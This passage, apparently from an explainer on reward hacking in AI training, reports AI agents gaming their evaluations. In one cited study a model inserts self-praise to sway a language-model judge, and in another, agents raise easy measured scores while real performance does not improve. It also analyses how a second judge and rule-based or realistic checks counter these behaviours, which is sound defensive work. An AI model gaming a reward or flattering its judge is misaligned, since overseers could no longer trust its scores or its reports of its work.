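A second judge helps if it has different weaknesses. Suppose the filter in the example accepts an attempt only when two judges agree, and their errors are independent. If the second judge accepts 83% of successes but only 40% of exploits, each round multiplies the ratio by

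(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.83 × 0.83) = 0.55

and the exploit dies out. If the second judge also accepts 95% of exploits, the factor is 1.31, compared with 1.14 for a single judge. Exploits then become as common as successes after 10 rounds instead of 20, because the extra judge mostly throws out successes. A judge from another developer is more likely to have different weaknesses than a second copy of the same model, but developers have to test this on actual exploits.

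Checking outcomes in the world stops the agent from influencing the verdict, at least on whatever the check covers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model judge supplies part of the reward, and the model being trained can raise that part by inserting praise for itself into the predicted response. The rest of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based check that praise can't affect, because it depends only on whether the prediction is right.

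A program can still measure the wrong thing. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revised code to improve its score on an easy-to-run measurement. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm design, the score improved but performance in more realistic tests did not. No language model judged the code in these tests, so replacing a language model judge with a measurement doesn't by itself prevent the problem. The check has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the result.
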